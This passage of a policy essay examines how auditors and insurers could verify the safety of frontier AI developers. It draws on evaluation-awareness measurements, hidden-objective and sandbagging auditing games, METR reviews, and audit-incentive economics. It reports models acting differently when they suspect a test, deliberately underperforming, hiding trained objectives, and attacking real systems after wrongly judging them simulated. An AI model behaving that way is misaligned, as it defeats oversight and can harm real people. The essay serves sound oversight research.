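The 96 per cent figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. In many of them, it may have dismissed the idea or behaved the same way regardless. Anthropic's measurements come closer to what an auditor needs. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of the test appeared to shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

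Cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. That effect matters more than how often the awareness occurs. A model will look safer than it is if it becomes more careful during tests, and more dangerous than it is if it takes risks because it thinks nothing is real.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 1 of every 100 tasks. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of 3,000 trials, only the other 120 are informative, and the chance that it passes all of them is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 per cent. An auditor who saw 3,000 clean trials would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the rate in real use was 1 in 100. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. But the error would be no smaller for a model that recognised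 every test.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that replayed the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

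An auditor should not excuse bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. For an insurer, this makes a failed test more informative than a passed one. A developer could argue that the failure would not have happened in real use, but it would need evidence that the model can tell tests from real use.

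### Auditors who searched for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a known defect. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, March 2025) describes a blind test of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it did not belong, and to hide this aim.

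Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, and they used several methods, including searching the data, provoking odd behaviour and reading the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This fits Casper and colleagues' argument about access, but four teams and one model are a very small sample. The successful teams also had an advantage that real auditors may lack. The researchers had planted the objective through documents that described the flaws, and a team could find those documents by searching the data. An unintended objective might leave no such documents. The experiment also could not measure how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

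AISI and its collaborators ran a test later that year that included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examines whether auditors can detect a model that hides a dangerous ability by performing worse than it can. One group of researchers prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another group tried to identify which ones did. AISI describes the exercise as an evaluation of ten detection methods.

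The investigators could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Behavioural tests failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training worked better, and even a single correct example could bring out the sandbagging models' full ability. But training sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

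An auditor can use this training to measure how dangerous a model could become, by retraining it and testing the result, whatever the reason for the improvement. The training is less reliable for finding out whether the model had lied about its ability, and often gives the wrong answer. The test for a backstop should therefore be the highest level of dangerous ability that auditors can bring out, regardless of whether the model was honest.

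### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to the report, the models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, severe misalignment affecting everything a model did was very unlikely to have escaped detection, and Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from a model misaligned only in some situations. Among the weaknesses of its case, Anthropic listed the possibility that its models were better at acting covertly, and more often aware of being tested, than it believed.

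Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

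The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

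If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its aims hardly matter. But that reassurance lasts only while models stay weak, and developers are working hardest to make them more capable. An insurer could accept METR's conclusion about the July models and still have little idea whether Anthropic's safeguards would contain a more capable one.

In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's tests, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. Its confidence also rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that auditors would not have before a model's release.

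In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence outside the company's report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

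A government would need to decide which of METR's judgements counted as a pass. If the test was whether auditors thought the risk was low, Anthropic would have passed in March, May and October. If Anthropic had to prove that the risk was low with its own evidence, it would have failed in May and October. The first test is easier to pass and relies on an opinion that auditors cannot fully support. The second might exclude every frontier developer.

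"Low" is also too vague for an insurer. A 1 per cent yearly chance of the $11 billion accident costs the public layer an expected $100 million a year, and a 0.1 per cent chance costs it $10 million. Either probability could reasonably be called low, and test statistics would not let METR choose between them with much confidence.

Deeper access has made METR's findings more specific. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), acknowledges that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations.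 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's judgement. A government insurer could avoid this problem by requiring the unredacted version.

### What audits can still catch

Audits are useful even though they cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe. A building inspector can see that an emergency exit is locked without being able to predict the year of a fire. If a missing safeguard had doubled a developer's yearly risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent, an auditor who found the problem would save taxpayers an expected $50 million a year, even if nobody knew either percentage.

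Auditors can catch false or misleading statements by comparing them with the records. In the May review, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". A more important example is the company's claims about the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private report gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers had no way to know how close the estimate was to two.

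Missing controls can be much more serious. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous biological requests, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic disclosed this in its August report, where it also downgraded its February verdict. An auditor who tested only the public product could have found the filters working perfectly, but one with access to the system settings could have listed every way of reaching the model and checked whether a filter covered each, which takes patience but no new science.

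An auditor can also test containment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An auditor could have found this fault, whatever the models' intentions, by trying to open an outside website from the test environment.

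Anthropic found only three of the four incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August while assembling records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The need to hand over complete records was enough to expose the gap, a benefit of outside review that testing the model would not have provided.

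Audits are also well suited to finding weak security, because auditors can attack a developer's systems directly. They might try to copy a harmless file from the server that holds the weights, or log in with the password of an employee who left last year. If either attempt works, the developer needs to fix the fault, and the insurer has a reason to delay cover. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, like any clean test, and a foreign intelligence service may have methods that the auditors do not.

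### Conditions that an auditor could verify

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against demanding verification too soon. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations and argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general for anyone to prove or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring the danger, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to gather and publish much more evidence before anyone writes standards.

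This objection is strong against a condition such as "the developer's models are under adequate control". It is weaker against a condition about a particular filter or server, which auditors can check without a theory of how AI might escape control. A government could start with these narrower conditions while researchers work on the broader ones.

| Possible condition of cover | Could an auditor verify it? |
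|---|---|
| Public safety claims match internal records | Yes, with unredacted documents and the underlying data |
| Safety filters cover every route to the model, including contractors and staff | Yes, for the routes and period examined |
| Test environments cannot reach the internet | Yes, by trying to connect from them |
| The developer carried out the tests it promised | Yes, from its records and by repeating a sample |
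| The weights are secure against theft | Partly; auditors can find weaknesses but cannot show that none remain |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Partly; retraining and skilled testing can reveal an ability but cannot prove its absence |
| The model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test | Not reliably |
| The yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 per cent | No |

The wording of the partly verifiable conditions matters a great deal. An auditor cannot honestly certify that a model's weights are secure, but could certify that a team of a stated size spent six weeks trying to steal them using an employee's account, and that the developer fixed every weakness the team found. The government could then decide how much reassurance a six-week test provides, and the insurer could compare specific test details across developers.

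## Who should choose and pay the auditor

If an audit team spends six weeks trying to steal a developer's model, the result helps taxpayers only if the team tried hard and reported everything it found. Auditor capture, in which an auditor comes to favour the interests of the company it examines, can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision. An auditor who hopes to keep a client might run an easier test, accept a weak explanation or describe a serious flaw as minor, and readers of the report could not easily tell.

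### Where capture comes from

The most familiar conflict of interest arises when the audited company pays the auditor. If the company pays after seeing the report, the auditor may lose its fee for giving bad news. Even if the company pays the whole fee in advance, the auditor may still want next year's contract.

Credit ratings offer some evidence on both, because companies that issue bonds often pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which bundle many debts into a single investment. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later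 downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The downgrades are stronger evidence, because a gap between two agencies does not show which one was wrong.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An issuer could then no longer withhold the fee after a poor rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

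Dependence on access can influence even an auditor that takes no payment. METR runs on donations. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers meter a model's use. A company that disliked one review could refuse to take part in the next. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

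Personal ties are harder to remove. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that METR would probably have to step aside if the independence rules for accountants applied to it. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

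AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating one. That is fair, but the shortage of qualified people is also the last source of capture. Few outsiders could replace a lenient evaluator, and most of the qualified ones have friends or former colleagues at the companies.

More money would help with the shortage. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Half of that money would come from Anthropic, which the new evaluators will examine. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding such work.

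### The terms evaluators accepted in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in late 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and both chose the evaluators themselves. Under the independence standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's six staff have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

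On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
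| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the developer can have removed from the report | Material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
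| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | No results on models that only OpenAI uses internally |

These terms give evaluators more freedom than they had a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Transluce now has editorial control of its report and can say whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also report which access requests OpenAI refused.

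An auditor's right to describe redactions is valuable, though it does not replace the missing evidence. For its November study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, METR worked under broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what was missing. The amount a company redacts can vary a lot with the subject. In its spring report on four developers, METR said that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

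Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The terms also allow Apollo to publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

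This gives the company some control over what readers learn from its whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that managers skipped a safety test. OpenAI could decline to confirm the engineer's statement, and unless Apollo found a record of the decision, readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm some statement.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' narrow scopes and lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. Only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says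 its access is not comparable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

OpenAI also sets the subject of each assessment. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR decides what to look for in that run, but it cannot switch to another that worries it more. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a government could not treat its work as an independent audit.

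Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a public insurer should not have to wait for publication to learn of a problem. If a missing safeguard adds $50 million a year to the public layer's expected cost, as in the earlier example, each 90-day delay costs taxpayers about $12 million. The insurer could require auditors to notify it immediately, even when publication is delayed.

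Transluce's restriction on internal models would need a similar exception. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If public reinsurance covered accidents with those models, the government would need the findings too.

### Whose money is at risk

An auditor is likely to examine most carefully the losses that matter to whoever hired it. There are four main ways to arrange this.

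| Who chooses | Who pays | Chooser's loss from an $11 billion accident | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Its part of the first $1 billion | It wants a pass |
| Private insurers | Insurers, who pass the cost on in premiums | Their part of the first $1 billion | They neglect risks to the public layer |
| The public scheme | Taxpayers or applicants | $10 billion of public money | Officials avoid failing an important company |
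| Nobody; a random draw from an approved list | A levy on all developers | None | The draw picks an auditor without the right skills |

A developer that chooses its own auditor has a reason to look for a lenient one, because it would lose public cover if it failed the audit. A private insurer has more reason to be strict, because it pays many smaller losses in full and a careful audit could save it money within a year or two.

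That reason is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a deeper audit would cost an extra $2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of the $11 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The audit would cut the expected loss by $11 million a year, but $10 million of that saving would go to the public layer. An insurer that carried the whole private retention would save only $1 million, so it would choose the cheaper audit. An insurer that covered $50 million of the retention would save $50,000.

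The government could give private insurers a stake in the public layer. If the insurer that holds the whole retention also had to pay a tenth of the public layer's losses, the deeper audit would save it $2 million, and it would just break even. But it would then owe $2 billion after the accident instead of $1 billion, and developers already struggle to find private cover for the first billion.

The public scheme has the most to gain from a strict audit, so it is the natural choice to hire the auditor. However, its officials would not lose their own money in an accident. If an accident has a 1 per cent chance each year, an official who serves for four years has about a 4 per cent chance of being in office when it happens. But failing a famous developer in an audit would cause trouble immediately. Officials might also want the developer to do well because the government uses its models.

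A pooled levy with random assignment would take this choice away from officials and developers. It would also cost developers far less than free public cover would be worth. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, and a second team repeated a fifth of the audits at the same price, the total would be $12 million a year, or $1.2 million per developer. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of oversight, so billing them for an audit pool would not be a large step.

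### The Gujarat experiment

Economists tested an arrangement much like this on factories in Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

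The regulator thought the audit reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, even though the rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could examine no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their licence for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the likely cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them.

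Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for two years, starting in 2009. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 in the treatment group and left 240 under the old rules. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
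- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which made them look both compliant and plausible. Auditors in the treatment group were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of about 80 per cent.

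Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at the same time. Their reports were more accurate for plants in the treatment group, where the client could not replace the auditor and someone might check its work. This is particularly good evidence that incentives made the difference, because the same firms worked under both arrangements.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution had also fallen in the treatment group, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. The most polluting plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. But the reform did not persuade more plants to submit audits. Each year, about 30 per cent of the treatment group submitted none, despite the threat of closure.

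The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself in the second year. The experiment also did not test whether companies would accept a levy, because the central fund used money raised for the study.

### Applying the result to AI

Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the package to reinforce one another. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator finds that an AI system lacks a safety filter, and expects to earn $500,000 in future profit from the developer if it keeps quiet. If the public scheme repeats 20 per cent of audits and the second team would notice the missing filter half the time, the evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. The fine for hiding the problem would then have to exceed $5 million to outweigh the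 profit. If the scheme assigned auditors at random, the developer could not reward the evaluator with more work, so a much smaller fine would be enough.

A second team can check an auditor's work only if it can repeat the measurement. Two competent laboratories that sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar results. Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so a scheme that paid auditors for accurate probabilities would have no true figure to compare their estimates with.

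A second team may repeat a test and get a different result even though the first team did nothing wrong. Suppose a skilled team has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness in a model's safeguards. The first team misses it 40 per cent of the time, and the second team then finds it in 60 per cent of those cases. In 24 per cent of repeated audits, the first auditor would look careless or dishonest despite having done a competent job. The scheme should therefore penalise wrong findings only on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a filter covers every route to the model or whether a test environment can reach the internet. For open-ended searches, it could check whether the auditor spent the promised time and used the promised methods.

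Developers also change their systems more often than factories change their equipment, so a second audit team that arrives 10 days later might examine a different model, or the same model with a repaired filter. The developer would have to keep a copy of the audited version and a record of its settings.

Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the plants, but a draw among four or five qualified AI evaluators would often pick one with close ties to the developer. OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest is partly a reasonable response to this problem. A public scheme could let a developer object on those grounds but keep the final decision for itself, so that the developer could not use objections to get a friendlier auditor.

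A newcomer might also lack the necessary skills. The scheme could group evaluators by speciality and draw separately from each group, so that a cybersecurity firm tested the defences around the model's weights and biologists tested the model on pathogens. If only one evaluator were suitable, the scheme would have to appoint it directly, but could still control the fee and the scope, and repeat some of the work.

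Governments have rarely fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had done so.

### Accreditation after Enron

The best-known attempt to reform auditing followed the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose accounts had hidden large debts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under the oversight of a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Companies still paid for their own audits, but the Act restricted the other services their auditors could sell them. The Securities and Exchange Commission added further limits and disclosure rules in 2003.

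A backstop could include a similar body to accredit AI auditors. Accreditation can keep out evaluators who lack the skills or security to handle a frontier model, and the threat of losing it gives the others a reason to audit honestly. But many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though the regulator could withdraw their certificates, so the threat needs to be backed by regular checks on auditors' work. Accreditation can also worsen a shortage of auditors if existing evaluators help write entry rules that newcomers cannot meet.

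California's plan to designate verification organisations would give a federal insurer a list of auditors, but the insurer would still need to check whether they could assess catastrophic risk. Evaluators have also begun to set standards for their own working conditions, such as AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe its terms at OpenAI. Using the standard could help an insurer compare what different auditors were able to see.

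Limits on auditors' other services would also be useful in AI auditing. An evaluator that earns $1 million from an audit and $20 million from helping the same developer build products has a reason to protect the larger contract. Accenture, for example, helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Before accrediting it to audit Anthropic, the administrators of a public scheme would want to know how much of that business depends on Anthropic's models. A strict ban on other services might exclude some of the few firms large enough to hire many evaluators, so the scheme could start by requiring auditors to disclose their income from those services.

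### Liability for a bad audit

Holding auditors liable for their mistakes would give them a reason to be careful even if the developer chose them. However, catastrophes are too rare and expensive for ordinary liability to work well.

Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million to audit the developer with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing the $11 billion accident. Suppose also that, if the accident happened, there would be a 10 per cent chance of a court finding the evaluator negligent and ordering it to pay the whole loss. Its expected liability would be $11 million a year, eleven times its fee. No evaluator could afford that, so most would refuse the work or qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could hold them to a conclusion. A non-profit with $20 million would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims in full.

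A cap on liability would keep evaluators in business but remove nearly all of their incentive to test thoroughly. If the evaluator owed no more than $10 million, its expected liability would fall to $10,000 a year. It could save more than that by skipping a few days of testing.

Penalizing evaluators when a second team proves they made an error would be more effective. If the scheme repeats a fifth of audits, an evaluator that wrongly certifies a filter faces a real chance of a fine within months, even if no accident happens. The government could still hold evaluators liable without limit for deliberate fraud. For honest mistakes, a fine of one or two times the audit fee would probably be enough under random assignment, and evaluators could insure against it more easily than against a share of an $11 billion loss.

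### Rotation and job moves

Replacing the auditor every few years limits the value of repeat business and brings in someone who has not already approved the company's methods. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it for audit firms. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reporting, since an auditor with a reputation for leniency could lose one plant as a client and find another.

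Rotation would be disruptive for frontier AI. An evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems, and the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would take several years. If only four evaluators could do the work, the same few people would also keep moving between the same companies under a three-year limit. Changing the lead investigator while keeping the rest of the team would preserve most of the knowledge. Sarbanes-Oxley does this by requiring the lead partner on an audit to change after five years.

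Rules on job moves should treat people who leave developers to become auditors differently from those who go the other way. Former employees bring knowledge that evaluators need, and a scheme could keep them off their old employer's audits for a year or two while letting them examine other developers. An auditor who hopes to join a developer has a more direct reason to soften a report. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A public scheme could bar auditors from working for a company for a year after examining it, but frontier developers pay so well that the scheme might have to raise auditors' salaries to attract people who would accept that restriction.

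## How compliance can rise without reducing risk

Even a competent and honest auditor can pass a developer that has become no safer. Suppose a backstop requires an alarm that alerts staff when someone copies a model's weights. One developer installs the alarm, but nobody responds to it. This is box-ticking, or complying with a rule without serving its purpose. Another developer moves its best security engineers from contractors' accounts to the alarm because the auditor scores only the alarm. This is a Goodhart effect, where a measure becomes a worse guide to its goal once people are rewarded for improving the measure. A third developer has no alarm but signs a statement that it has one, which is false attestation.

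Punishing lies would deter the third developer but do nothing about the second, which told the truth and passed.

### How a score loses its meaning

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Their basic model closely resembles an eligibility test. A regulator cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a measure, M, and accepts every case in which M reaches a threshold.

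| Type | How the measure fails | AI safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | The top-scoring developer is partly one whose auditors happened to miss something |
| Extremal | The link holds for ordinary scores but breaks at the extremes | Fewer test failures usually mean a safer model, but a model with none may have recognised the tests |
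| Causal | The regulator changes the measure without changing what used to lie behind it | Careful managers tend to hire large safety teams; a rule requiring 200 safety staff produces the teams without the care |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A developer trains its model on the auditor's known test questions |

The regressional effect can occur even when everyone is honest. Suppose audit scores average 50, and half of the variation between developers reflects real differences in safety and half is random audit error. If a developer scores 70, only about half of its 20-point lead over the average is likely to be real, so the best estimate of its true score is 60. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure. A government could correct for it by marking down high scores if it knew how large the errors were.

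Adversarial effects include what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. In the story, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A backstop that gave developers credit for every flaw they found and fixed could have a similar result, because developers could leave easy flaws in their models to fix later.

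El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. This is worrying for catastrophic risk, where an audit score might be roughly right for nine developers and understate the tenth's risk a hundredfold.

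### Work that nobody scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding one kind of work can damage another. In its model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. For each task, the employer sees an imperfect signal of effort or none at all. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward proportional to each signal. If the burden on the worker depends on total effort, a larger reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. The best contract may then be a fixed wage alone, even when the employer can measure one task well.

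Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating. That was false attestation, whereas merely drilling pupils for the test would have caused a Goodhart effect.

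Suppose an AI developer has 20 people testing its filters against known attacks and another 20 looking for dangers nobody has thought of. Auditors can score only the first team's work. Known attacks and unknown dangers each contribute 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of an $11 billion accident. To raise its score, the developer moves 15 people from the second team to the first. The risk from known attacks falls only to 0.2 points, because the first 20 people had already found most of the flaws, while the risk from unknown dangers rises to 0.4. The audit score improves, but the public layer's expected cost rises from $50 million to $60 million a year.

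A developer could avoid this by hiring more people, but experienced safety researchers are scarce. Nor could the government simply copy the fixed wage, which works for teachers who would teach well without a bonus. The equivalent for a developer is free, unconditional cover, which gives it little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding a hard-to-measure task, and can also assign easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A backstop could therefore require a separate team for open-ended safety research and forbid the developer from using its members to prepare for audits. An auditor could check that the team existed and had not shrunk, but not whether its research was good.

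### When faking is cheaper

Suppose the conditions for public cover cost $15 million a year to meet properly and $3 million to fake, with policies that nobody follows and records that nobody reads. If the government catches a fake, the developer loses cover worth $30 million, the yearly value of free public cover to the developer with $4 billion in the running example. If the chance of detection is d, faking costs an average of 3 + 30d million dollars. Real compliance is cheaper when:

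3 + 30d > 15

The government would therefore have to catch more than 40 per cent of fakes (d > 0.4). For the developer with $11 billion, whose cover is worth $100 million a year, 12 per cent would be enough. So the threat of losing cover, like ordinary liability, deters the poorer developer less.

A fine would help, but with the 10 per cent chance of detection in the earlier example of repeated audits, the total penalty would have to exceed $120 million. For the poorer developer, that means a fine of more than $90 million on top of losing its cover, far above SB 53's maximum.

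The calculation leaves out honest developers that fail inspection by mistake. If the chance of this is e, real compliance costs 15 + 30e, and d must exceed e by more than 0.4. An inspector who caught half of the fakes but also failed a fifth of honest developers would fall short, because the gap would be only 0.3. Real safeguards may also reduce the developer's own expected losses. If they saved it $5 million a year, the required chance of detection, with no mistaken failures, would fall from 40 to about 23 per cent. Fear of losing customers or facing prosecution would lower it further.

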